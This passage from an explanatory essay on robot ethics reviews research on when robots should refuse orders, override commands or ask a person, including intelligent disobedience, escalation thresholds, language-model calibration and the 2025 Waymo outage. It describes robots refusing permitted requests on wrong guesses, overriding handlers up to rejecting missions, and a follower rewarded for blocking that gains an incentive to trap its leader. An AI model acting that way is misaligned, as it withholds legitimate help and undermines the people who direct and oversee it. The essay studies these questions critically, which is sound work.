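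3. Can it do the task now, given its other goals?
4. Does its role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. Would doing it violate any norm?

Few people object to a robot refusing an order because it does not know how to carry it out or has a broken arm. The disagreement is over whether it should also refuse because of its role or because an order would violate norms. Briggs, Williams and colleagues defend these further grounds in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, using examples of robots that obey too readily. One robot follows a stranger down the street because the stranger asked it to. Another, told by a building contractor to get one more plank for the floor, rips a board off the neighbour's fence. The contractor's order is proper and the fault lies in how the robot carries it out, so a robot that checked only the wording of orders would miss it.

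Refusing can also protect people other than the one giving the order. If someone tells a robot to walk off a cliff because they haven't noticed the cliff, an objection alerts them to it. If they mean to destroy the robot, a refusal protects its owner.

Briggs and Scheutz express the tests of role and norms in a single rule:

obliged(X) ∧ ¬permitted(not X) ⇒ goal(X)

The robot adopts X as a goal if its role obliges it to do X and no norm permits it to leave X undone. The demonstration includes one such norm, which permits the robot to decline anything that might harm anyone, including itself. A person who is allowed to refuse a risky job can still choose to do it, but under this rule the robot always refuses when it is permitted to, unless an exception applies.

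The demonstration used a Nao, a small humanoid, standing near the edge of a table. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected nothing to step on, so it refused and explained why. When the person repeated the order, it objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order again, and it walked. The rule about edges allows exceptions, and the promise counted as one. The demonstration included no check on whether the person could catch the robot or intended to, so a false promise could also have made it walk off the table.

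Still, the exchange shows why refusing with a reason is better than silently failing to act. Briggs and colleagues apply the point to Speedy, the robot in *Runaround* that never reported its difficulty. In their rewritten version, the robot refuses and radios that the vapours could damage it. An engineer then supplies the fact it was missing, that people will die without the selenium, and the robot goes ahead.

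People sometimes seem to take a robot's objections seriously. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues review, participants told a robot to knock down towers of drink cans, one of which they had just watched a robot finish building. The robot protested when they chose that tower, showed signs of distress if they insisted, and gave in after three repeated requests. Roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot stopped protesting. The effect held for robots of different shapes and for both written and spoken protests. But a hidden person was controlling the robot, so the experiments tested how people respond to a refusal, not whether software can judge when to refuse. The stakes were also low, since participants who stopped gave up only the chance to knock over some cans.

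How a robot words its refusal also matters. Briggs and colleagues showed 58 people videos of a humanoid robot teaching two players the board game Battleship. While one player was out of the room, the other asked the robot either for a hint or to check the absent player's wallet for money. The robot replied with either a gentle question about whether the player should be asking or a flat rebuke that the request was wrong. Viewers found the rebuke too harsh for the hint, and there was weaker evidence that they found the question too mild for the wallet. Only the rebuke over the hint clearly made them like the robot less, so a robot that is unsure how serious a request is should probably use the gentler reply.

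A robot's refusal should not be so gentle that the robot seems willing to comply. Briggs and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that when a robot only asks for clarification of an improper request, it may weaken the norm the request violates, both for the person asking and for any bystanders. For example, if a robot told to steal a wallet asked "whose wallet do you mean?", it might leave the impression that stealing some wallets is acceptable.

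### Intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs learn to disobey when a handler's command would lead into danger, and trainers call this intelligent disobedience. Mirsky proposes it as a model for robots, in five steps:

1. The robot has standing objectives, such as keeping its handler safe.
2. It works out what the handler wants at the moment.
3. It infers how the handler plans to get it.
4. It checks whether that plan fits both the handler's immediate aim and the standing objectives.
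5. If they conflict, it mediates, by suggesting another plan, asking a question or, if necessary, overriding the command.

Inferring the plan is the main addition to Briggs and Scheutz's tests. Suppose a blind person tells a guide robot to take the next left. The turn is safe, but the route leads to a crossing that the person cannot manage. A robot that judged one order at a time would obey until the kerb and then refuse, whereas one that had inferred the route could propose another route before the turn, and the person would still reach their destination.

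A robot that infers people's plans can also get them wrong. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes the case of Mohammed, a resident with breathing problems and depression. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. The robot offers chewing gum. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants a cigarette, refuses because smoking would harm his health and break the home's rules, and suggests meditation or a talk with a nurse.

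Paster and colleagues point out the weakness themselves. Their robot's model of stress relief contains only gum, meditation and smoking, so once Mohammed turns down the gum, the robot takes his insistence as evidence that he wants to smoke, though he may want his phone. Even if he does want to smoke, the framework assumes he shares the goal of protecting his health, when he might choose the cigarette if the decision were his. If the robot guesses his plan wrong, he loses access to his own belongings. The framework leaves designers to decide which values justify a refusal, and it gives no explicit guidance on what to do when several users have conflicting aims.

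Mirsky also matches disobedience to a robot's level of autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 5 adapted from the one for driverless cars. At level 2, a guide dog refuses to step into the road. At level 3, it briefly takes control and pulls its handler away from an obstacle. At level 4, a warehouse robot might break through the fence that confines it to carry explosives away from a fire. At level 5, a robot might reject its mission altogether. The case for refusal does not automatically extend to breaking through a fence. Refusing to step into the road leaves the person and robot on the pavement, while breaking through the fence sends a machine carrying explosives into places where nobody expects it, so the evidence that its judgement is sound would need to be much stronger.

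### A game between a person and a guide

In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) use game theory to ask when intelligent disobedience gets a person safely to their goal. Their game has a leader, like the handler, and a follower, like the dog. The leader proposes a move and the follower either obeys or disobeys. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes and the leader proposes again.

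The leader can tell which moves reach the goal, but cannot tell which of the other moves are harmful. The follower can tell goal-reaching, harmful and harmless moves apart. The leader gains a point for reaching the goal and loses one for coming to harm. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful move and loses one for blocking any other move.

The follower's best strategy is to block harmful moves and obey everything else. The leader can then propose moves without knowing which are dangerous, and rely on the follower to block those that are. If a safe path to the goal exists, the two reach the goal in a finite number of moves. The follower needs no reward for reaching the goal, so designers could build a robot that specialises in safety and lets the person choose the destination.

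The exception is what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of positions from which no move reaches the goal and no exit is safe. For example, a guide robot might lead its owner into a courtyard where every exit opens onto a fast road. The robot can block each attempt to leave, which keeps the owner unharmed but unable to get home.

The scoring makes matters worse because it rewards the follower for every harmful move it blocks. A follower could collect points in a trap forever, so it has an incentive to steer the leader into one. More generally, rewarding a robot for refusing can teach it to prefer situations where there is something to refuse. Hornig and Mirsky show that the leader can avoid such traps by sticking to moves that head for the goal. Designers could also remove the incentive by penalising the follower for letting harm happen instead of rewarding it for each block.

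These theoretical results assume that the follower never mistakes a harmful move for a safe one and that the surroundings do not change. The second assumption fails within seconds in traffic, where a crossing that was dangerous a moment ago may now be clear.

### When other people need help

A robot may also have moral reason to depart from a proper order when it comes across someone else in need. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, test five ways of handling this in a simulated rescue. A person assigns the robot one victim to bring to safety. Four others are scattered over a grid of 400 squares, along with hazard zones that the robot's norms require it to avoid. Each victim has a deadline, and the robot can carry two people at a time.

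The amoral agent heads for the assigned victim and ignores everything else. The utilitarian agent turns aside for a nearby victim whenever its formula predicts a better overall result. The deontic (duty-based) agent sticks to its assignment and avoids hazard zones. The utilitarian-deontic agent also avoids hazard zones, but turns aside for other victims. The dutiful agent avoids them too, but turns aside only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

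Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested all five on the same 1,000 random scenarios, once with hazard zones that slowed the robot and once with hazard zones that did not. The table shows the results without the slowdown.

| Agent | Turns aside for others | Keeps out of hazard zones | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | 63% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | 81% |
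| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | 51% |
| Dutiful | If the assigned rescue is still possible | Yes | 81% |

The dutiful agent was reliable and also rescued more people, averaging 1.54 victims per run against 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. The agents that turned aside freely did worse because they lacked commitment, as did the robot that went back and forth between two proxies. However, these agents lost the assigned victim by changing course once too often, not by going back and forth.

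The dutiful agent is allowed only one extra rescue per mission, while the utilitarian-deontic agent has no such cap. Some of the dutiful agent's advantage could therefore come from the cap rather than from its check on whether the assigned rescue is still possible.

The table also shows that the norm can prevent rescues. When hazard zones caused no delay, the amoral agent always reached the assigned victim, while the deontic agent failed in 19 percent of runs because it would not enter them. When the zones did slow the robot down, the deontic agent succeeded in 81 percent of runs and the amoral agent in 73 percent. A ban on entering dangerous areas is good policy if those areas trap rescue vehicles, but otherwise it leaves people to die, and a robot that follows it without exception cannot tell the difference. The simulation contains only one norm, so it cannot show how the deontic agent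 would cope when two norms conflict.

### Learning the rules from text

The governor of 2009 needed a programmer to write out every prohibition. A recent design tries to avoid this by learning from examples. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, describe a governor for a robot arm that combines a language model with a fixed rule. It reads a written description of the arm's next task and estimates the probability p that the task is ethically unsafe. It then calculates a risk score:

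R = 0.6 × p + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

If R is below a set threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise the governor overrides the task and moves the arm to a safe pose.

Uncertainty here is 1 minus the probability of the model's more likely answer, and variance measures how far apart the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" are. The formula is meant to make the governor more careful when the model is unsure, but it barely does so because variance is highest when the model is sure, which counteracts the uncertainty term. With only two possible answers, the two terms together always add between 0.05 and 0.1 to the score, so the result depends almost entirely on p.

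The model is DistilBERT, a small language model. The researchers trained it on part of the ETHICS dataset, a collection of short written descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and tested it on examples they had held back. It classified 1,173 acceptable and 866 unacceptable examples correctly, for an overall accuracy of about 73 percent. It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable examples and, more importantly, missed 419 unacceptable ones, almost a third of that group.

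With longer training, the model memorised its examples and got worse at judging new ones. Its error on the training examples fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05, while its error on the held-back examples rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75. The researchers suggest that this fits the purpose of a cautious safety filter, but the model misses a third of what it should catch, so it is not cautious.

They tested the governor only in simulation, on written descriptions of tasks for a robot arm. They call its response "low-latency" but don't report the delay, so readers can't tell whether it could stop a real arm in time. Because the governor scores only the description, "Pass the knife to the man at the table" would get the same score whether the man was about to carve a roast or was threatening his wife. The researchers plan to add cameras and proximity sensors.

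The newer design also allows a task by default and blocks it only if the score is too high, whereas Arkin's governor blocks lethal force unless a rule requires it. Allowing by default makes sense for ordinary work, because an arm that needed authorisation for every movement would get little done. But it also lets through every wrongful act that the model fails to detect.

Researchers have proposed many designs for ethical robots, but Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, knew of none in real-world use and expected none for some years. The title reflects a change of mind, which Winfield attributes to the risk that unscrupulous people could tamper with a robot's ethics.

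At least one physical demonstration has taken place since. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a trial on ARI, a humanoid that guided a user through an exercise session while separate software enforced an ethical rule. The trial showed that such software can direct a real machine, but it covered only one representative rule and did not measure how often the software would go wrong. The rule also required little judgement from the robot, because when its condition applied, ARI asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue.

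## The view that the robot should pause and ask a person

ARI asked its user to choose, so it only had to recognise when someone else should choose. Supporters of escalation want robots to handle ethical conflicts in general this way. A care robot that cannot weigh a resident's privacy against the risk of a broken hip may still be able to recognise that it should not decide alone.

Asking a question can also prevent mistakes that a refusal would leave uncorrected. If the robot that would not fetch Mohammed's bag had asked what he needed from it, he could have corrected any wrong guess the robot had made.

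Asking also keeps responsibility with people. If a robot obeys the resident on the floor and she dies there, her family may struggle to find anyone who decided to leave her. If the robot left her because the night nurse told it to, a trained person made that decision and the care home can ask the nurse why. This holds only if the nurse had enough time and information to decide properly, and people do not always judge well when a machine consults them. A related argument, known as the off-switch game, is that a machine has a reason to let people switch it off if it is unsure what they want.

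People who hold this view still need a rule for when the robot should ask, because a robot that asks about everything saves nobody any work, and one that hardly ever asks is little different from one that decides alone.

### When a question is worth its cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive such a rule for software agents by comparing two costs. Suppose a robot has picked the act it thinks best, and p is the chance that it is right. If it acts, it pays nothing when it is right and the full cost of an error when it is wrong, so on average acting costs (1 − p) × the cost of an error. If it asks, it always pays for the person's time. It should therefore ask when

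cost of asking < (1 − p) × cost of error

which is the same as

p < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of error)

If an error is 4 times as bad as stopping to ask, the confidence threshold for acting without asking is 1 − 1/4, or 75 percent. The threshold rises to 98 percent if an error is 50 times as bad, so a robot that is right 95 times in 100 should still ask.

The rule needs an accurate value of p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in either direction raises the average cost. For example, if the right threshold is 75 percent, a robot that overestimates its chances by 10 points will in effect use 65 percent, and will act on many doubtful judgements that it should have handed to a person.

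The formula also assumes that the person answers at once and is always right. Dropping both assumptions goes beyond the paper but takes only one more step. Let h be the chance that the person gives a wrong answer, and add a cost for the time the robot spends waiting. Asking now costs the question, plus the wait, plus h × the cost of an error. The robot should ask when

p < 1 − h − (cost of asking + cost of waiting) ÷ cost of error

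If the penalties are 1 for a question, 9 for a wait and 50 for an error, and the person is wrong one time in ten, the threshold is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2, or 70 percent. The simple rule gave 98 percent with the same penalties for a question and an error. Waiting accounts for 18 points of the difference and human error for the other 10. The value of h should be the person's error rate on the cases the robot refers, which are probably harder than average.

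Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, had already published a threshold for asking that allows for a fallible helper, though it has no separate penalty for waiting. Their simulated robot arm has failed at a task and must either repair the fault it suspects or ask a person what went wrong. Relative to a retry, the penalty is 10 times as large for a wrong repair and 3 times as large for a question. The helper names the true cause 80 percent of the time, gives a vague reply 15 percent of the time and is wrong 5 percent of the time. With these figures, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than a 59 percent chance of being right. If the penalty for a question is also 10 times as large, the robot should never ask.

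When a robot chooses between two acts, the one it prefers always has at least a 50 percent chance of being right, because otherwise it would prefer the other. If the threshold is below 50 percent, asking is therefore never worthwhile, and the robot should decide alone.

### Applying the rule to the fallen resident

Suppose the care robot is 80 percent sure that it should do as the resident says and call nobody. It should still ask the nurse, because the resident would lie on the floor just as long if the robot obeyed her, so waiting for the nurse does almost no extra harm. Under the extended rule, with the figures above, it seems the robot should leave her because 80 percent is above the threshold of 70. But that threshold counts her time on the floor as a harm of asking. Without that harm, the threshold is 88 percent, which is higher than the robot's confidence.

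Now suppose the robot is 80 percent sure that she needs an ambulance. Asking the nurse first would delay the ambulance. Once the harm of that delay is counted, the threshold for calling without asking is 70 percent, so the robot should call straight away. The same degree of confidence can therefore justify acting in one direction and asking in the other. The case for calling is stronger if a needless ambulance is a smaller mistake than an untreated fracture. If the harm of a needless ambulance is only 10, asking and waiting is as bad as the worst result of calling immediately.

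These figures assign a penalty of 1 to asking the nurse, as if asking only took up her time. On Sorell's view, telling the nurse about a competent adult's minor fall is itself a wrong. If that wrong raises the penalty to 30, the threshold for obeying the resident falls to 30 percent and the robot should keep quiet. The calculation can't determine which penalty is better, so someone has to decide how much the resident's privacy matters. The resident has a strong claim to be consulted about this before she falls.

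The robot can also ask the resident herself whether she can move her legs. This takes a few seconds, reveals nothing to anyone else and might make clear how badly she is hurt. But if she is confused after hitting her head, her answers will be less reliable, which raises h.

### How well language models judge when to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models from four families on records of human decisions. The models predicted, for example, whether a lender approved a loan, whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking, whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer preferred. They also received a hint with a stated accuracy, such as that lenders approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. After making a prediction, each model chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

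The researchers used hints of different accuracy to estimate the chance of being right at which each model handed half its cases to a person. This implicit threshold ranged from 53 percent to over 100 percent. A threshold over 100 means that, on the fitted line, the model would hand over most cases even if it were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano had a threshold of 91 percent, and the larger GPT-5-mini had one of 53 percent. No threshold was wrong in itself, because the models had no information about the consequences of errors or of asking in this part of the study. But a robot maker who swaps one model for another could unintentionally change how often the robot asks.

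The researchers then removed the hints and used each model's behaviour to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66 percent of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

Telling a model the penalties for errors and for asking helped mainly when it also used extended reasoning. When errors were penalized 4 times as heavily as asking, the small model Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and asking 62 percent of the time. Stating the penalties raised that to 64 percent, and stating them with extended reasoning switched on raised it to 79 percent. GPT-5-mini improved from 65 to 87 percent with both.

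Training worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the model's accuracy, p, from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error, and compared the result with the cost of asking. It then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film task, which was not in the training. Without the hint, however, the model made up a value for p, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and at the 4-to-1 cost ratio it chose correctly only 48 to 68 percent of the time. The training had taught it to apply the rule, but a robot beside a fallen resident would still have to estimate p for itself.

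The study also included dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. In one, the car either kills two elderly pedestrians who are crossing legally or swerves and kills three passengers. Six of the models took this test and passed on roughly 68 to 100 percent of the dilemmas.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret these rates as appropriate uncertainty about questions with no objectively correct answer. That is plausible for Qwen3.5-9B, which tended to act in the other tasks but passed on about 70 percent of the dilemmas. It is less convincing for Llama 3.3 70B, which passed on most cases whatever the subject. The text also stated how many people were on each side of a dilemma and what each choice would result in, so the models did not have to detect a conflict from camera images and unclear speech. A real car facing such a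 dilemma would have no time to ask anyone.

Images make the task much harder. Pathak and Krishna tested six smaller vision-language models, which interpret pictures as well as text. They showed the models frames of a robot arm's failed attempts and asked what had gone wrong. The answers depended heavily on the layout of the question. In three cases, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning reduced how often it was chosen from 78–100 percent of the time to 6 percent or less.

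The same models then had to choose between acting and asking, and none adjusted sensibly when the penalty for asking rose from 1 to 10. Three asked almost every time at every penalty level, while Llama 3.2 asked in only 19 to 29 percent of cases even when the penalty was low. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision on a model's measured accuracy and the stated penalties, not on its self-reported confidence. All six models were small by 2026 standards, so larger ones might do better.

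### Conformal prediction and robots that ask

One way to use measured accuracy is conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a list of options with a known chance of including the right one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots in a system called KnowNo. It works as follows:

1. A person gives an instruction, such as "place the bowl in the microwave", when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter.
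2. A language model lists up to four possible next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

In these experiments, the researchers set the cut-off using 400 practice situations in which people had marked the right option. For each situation, they calculated a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. To include the right option at least 85 percent of the time, they ranked the scores from lowest to highest and took the 341st as the cut-off, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. In practice, they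 used a slightly stricter cut-off to allow for an unlucky set of practice situations.

The guarantee holds even when the model is poor. A poor model gives low probabilities to the right options, which lowers the cut-off and leaves more options on the list, so the robot asks more often. In one test, a real arm sorted toy food according to the tastes of a simulated person. The target was 75 percent success, and the arm achieved 74 percent with help and 38 percent without it, but it needed help at least once in 92 percent of trials.

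The guarantee holds on average across situations like the practice ones, and only if the person answers faithfully. It also counts every mistake equally. A 15 percent allowance for mistakes may be fine for sorting toy food but far too high for deciding whether to leave someone on the floor, so designers would need a separate, stricter cut-off for serious decisions. Someone also has to mark the right option in each practice situation, and in ethical conflicts people may disagree about which option that is.

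KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever the person chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped that assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, testing their software on a Franka robot arm. The software predicts the results of ten possible movements, describes them in words and uses conformal prediction to narrow down a list of those descriptions plus "none of the above". If one movement is left, the arm performs it. If several are left, it asks a question, for instance when someone tells it to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side" and it has not been told whether they are left-handed. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the person to take over the controls.

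A robot that distinguishes a quick question from a request to take over saves people work. In a task with a cup and two bins, people had to intervene in 6 percent of the steps when the robot arm made this distinction, 10 percent when a person watched the arm and decided when to step in, and 16 percent when the arm asked for help whenever several versions of its control software disagreed.

KnowNo also needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty without them. The system looks up similar pictures and instructions in a labelled collection and checks how often the model was right about them. The robot has reason to ask a person, or to move an obstacle for a better view, if the model tends to fail in similar cases or if the collection has too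 few of them to judge. This could prevent it from handing someone disinfectant instead of hairspray, for example.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in 70 trials on a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, using instructions such as "pick all medical objects". The versions that used the estimates succeeded significantly more often than GPT-5.1 did without them. GPT-5.1 still succeeded less often when given the same object-detection software, so its main fault was committing too early to the wrong object.

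A robot can also learn when help is likely to be useful. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained software for an exploring robot on records of 134 simulated missions. The software predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and with help. These predictions correspond loosely to p and 1 − h in the extended rule. In a study with a physical robot, the software cut unnecessary alerts and gave novices more support without making experts less effective.

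These comparisons depend on where the designers set the threshold. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends that researchers report their calibration data and how often a robot asks for help, as well as how often it succeeds. A high success rate says little about the robot's own ability if a person made most of the decisions. The robots in these studies asked which object someone meant or how to get past an obstacle, and the researchers did not test them on ethical conflicts.

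### When every robot asks at once

Pausing to ask a person can work for one robot but fail when a whole fleet does it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they sometimes also send a remote worker a request to confirm that their choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some waited at junctions for answers.

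In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area during the peak of the outage. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 pm, so some must have stopped more than once, though some accounts describe the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

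According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The city's staff could not get through to Waymo either. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes a statement by the head of the emergency management department that they made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency services. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires such lines to connect callers to a person within 30 seconds.

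Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Each car stopped and asked for help when unsure, roughly as its designers intended. However, Waymo (2026) says it has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough when cars run into trouble at different times, but a power cut gives hundreds of them the same reason to ask within minutes.

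Assistants can quickly be overwhelmed if cars ask for help more often. Suppose 400 cars are in the dark area and 20 assistants are available, each taking one minute per request. If each car asks after every 40 minutes of driving, the assistants receive about 10 requests a minute and can answer immediately. If each car asks more often than about every 20 minutes, requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them.

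If each car asks after every 10 minutes of driving, requests arrive almost twice as fast as the assistants can handle them. The assistants can give only 20 answers a minute, so each of the 400 cars gets one every 20 minutes. It drives for 10 of those minutes and stands still for the other 10, so about 200 cars are stationary at any moment. If the cars ask after every 5 minutes of driving, about 300 are stationary. The real figures are not public. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Edward Markey questioned seven operators of driverless vehicles in early 2026, and none disclosed how often its remote staff step in.

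The extended rule suggests that robots should ask less as the queue grows, because the penalty for waiting rises. With the values used earlier, a waiting penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 70 percent, and a penalty of 19 gives 50 percent. At 50 percent, a robot with two options should rely on its own judgement. The penalty has to include the delay to the ambulance stuck behind the car, because a car that counts only its own passenger's delay will ask too often.

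Waymo made a similar adjustment after the power cut. It began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with dark signals more decisively, which in effect answers a common question once for the whole fleet. This is reasonable if the cars usually make the right choice at these junctions, as their 7,000 crossings suggest, but it would be a bad way to shorten a queue of questions that the cars tend to get wrong.

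The order in which assistants answer also matters. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others. Freeing one car may achieve nothing until the car in front has moved, so assistants who treat each request separately can waste their answers. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had since set up a system for deciding which problems to deal with first.

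Hiring more assistants would shorten the queue but would not improve their answers. All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Senator Markey's office (2026) notes that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

A care home could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a fire alarm prompts 12 robots to consult one night nurse and each question takes her five minutes, the last robot waits 55 minutes.

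### What a good request contains

A person who has only a minute to answer needs to know what the conflict is, what the options are, how much time is left and what the robot will do if nobody replies. The care robot might send the night nurse this message:

"Mrs Hill is on her bedroom floor. She is awake and has told me not to call anyone, but she cannot put weight on her left leg. I can call emergency support, call her daughter or stay with her, or you can tell me to do something else. Please answer within two minutes. If you do not, I will call emergency support."

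The message gives both sides of the conflict. If it reported only the fall, the nurse might send an ambulance without learning that Mrs Hill had refused one. It also reports the state of her leg, the fact most likely to change the decision. It leaves out the rest of her medical history, which limits the intrusion on her privacy.

Robots do not phrase questions this well by default. Pathak and Krishna examined the questions from two models and found none that simply asked what had gone wrong. Most sought confirmation of a cause the model already treated as likely, and few were about the cause it was most uncertain of. A nurse who is asked only "Shall I leave her to rest?" may say yes because the question does not mention the leg.

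The models could also misunderstand the reply. When the simulated helper used the same words as the list of options, two of the four models tested identified the right cause in nearly 80 percent of cases. When the helper described the problem as a person might, they did so in only about 50 percent. The reply "it skidded out" led to the conclusion that the object had never been there. The robot can reduce this risk by offering a short list of options and by repeating its understanding of the answer before it acts. The list still needs a "none of these" choice, as KnowNo's has, because the robot may have missed the best option.

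The situation should determine the deadline. Under the prototype home robot's four-minute rule, a robot that has spent two minutes talking to Mrs Hill has two left for the nurse. If the first person it contacts has not opened the message, the robot should try a second person before the time runs out.

Sometimes nobody will answer, so the people who run the service should choose a fallback for the robot in advance. The robot should not treat silence as permission, because the nurse may never have seen the message. Staying put is the easiest fallback to program, but it is not always safe, and it left Waymo's cars standing at dark junctions. For Mrs Hill, calling an ambulance is the better choice, because she can send the crew away, whereas a night on the floor with a broken hip could kill her.

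## The view that moral judgement should be kept out of robots

Supporters of the fourth view want people to make all of a robot's moral decisions in advance. Where that is impossible, they would give the job to a person. For example, if the robot calls an ambulance because the night nurse has not answered within two minutes, it is only following a timer. The people who run the care home made the moral decision when they chose that fallback.

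Opponents of moral judgement in robots argue that a robot with a narrow task is easier to test, and that if it hurts someone, it is easier to find out who gave it that task. Moral reasoning, they say, makes a robot less predictable and gives attackers something to corrupt. It may also lead buyers to use the robot where they shouldn't, and then to blame its judgement when things go wrong. They conclude that if simpler precautions prevent most of the same harm, moral reasoning is not worth these drawbacks, even if robots are capable of it.

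Sceptics oppose robots that contain a representation of ethical principles and work out what those principles require in a new situation. These robots are explicit ethical agents, which many writers call artificial moral agents. They do not object to machines that behave well because their makers designed them well. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right amount although nothing in its software represents honesty. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, follow the philosopher James Moor in calling such a machine an implicit ethical agent.

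### The usual reasons for building moral robots

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that none of the reasons researchers give for building moral robots is good enough. One reason given is that moral robots are inevitable, because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in such places without taking on a moral role. For example, nobody expects a therapy dog in a care home to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls, estimates the risk that someone is having a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do.

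*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate replies from eight authors, who often disagree with each other. Fabio Fossa argues that Corti proves little because it only supports a human operator on an emergency line. If a city automated the whole line, the software would take over the operator's moral role along with the rest of the job. Fossa considers programming machines to halt themselves whenever a situation calls for moral evaluation, but objects that they would no longer work on their own and would lose their appeal. Winfield, another contributor, agrees with the critics that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. Fossa is right that the moral role comes with the task, but people still choose which tasks to automate.

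A stronger reason for giving robots moral reasoning is that it would keep them from harming people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that engineers already know how to prevent harm. Lift doors have sensors, lawn mowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. They argue that a robot that avoids hurting people is a safe robot, and that calling it moral invites users to believe it cares about them.

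Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is sometimes not enough. A robot that is only safe will not push anyone into a river, but it will not rescue anyone from one either. A robot that distributes scarce medicine has to put one patient's safety before another's. The safest course can also be wrong, as when a robot insists on medicine that a competent patient has refused. Fossa imagines a weak but clear-headed patient who decides to stop eating. Her robot wrongs her by continuing to feed her, even though it does so safely, without injuring her.

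These cases show that the makers must consider more than safety, but they do not show that the robot itself must reason morally. The makers could program the feeding robot to stop and tell a nurse when a patient refuses food. The robot would need no more moral reasoning to do this than a cash machine needs to pay out the right banknotes. The rule is harder to write if some patients refuse food because of dementia.

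Another common argument for giving robots moral competence is that they need it to govern themselves if they are too complex for anyone to predict what they will do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such robots work. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, makes moves its designers can't predict, but it can't hurt anyone because all it does is play Go. Robbins later called this approach "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, keeps hot water and moving parts inside a box, whereas a humanoid robot washing dishes at a sink might hit someone.

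Formosa and Ryan object that enveloping a driverless car would mean banning pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers from the zones where it runs. Outside those zones, people would still face human drivers, who may well be more dangerous than driverless cars. Even inside a zone, a car could break down in front of another, or an animal could get in. Envelopment suits a robot that carries laundry down a service corridor much better than one that shares a flat with Mrs Hill.

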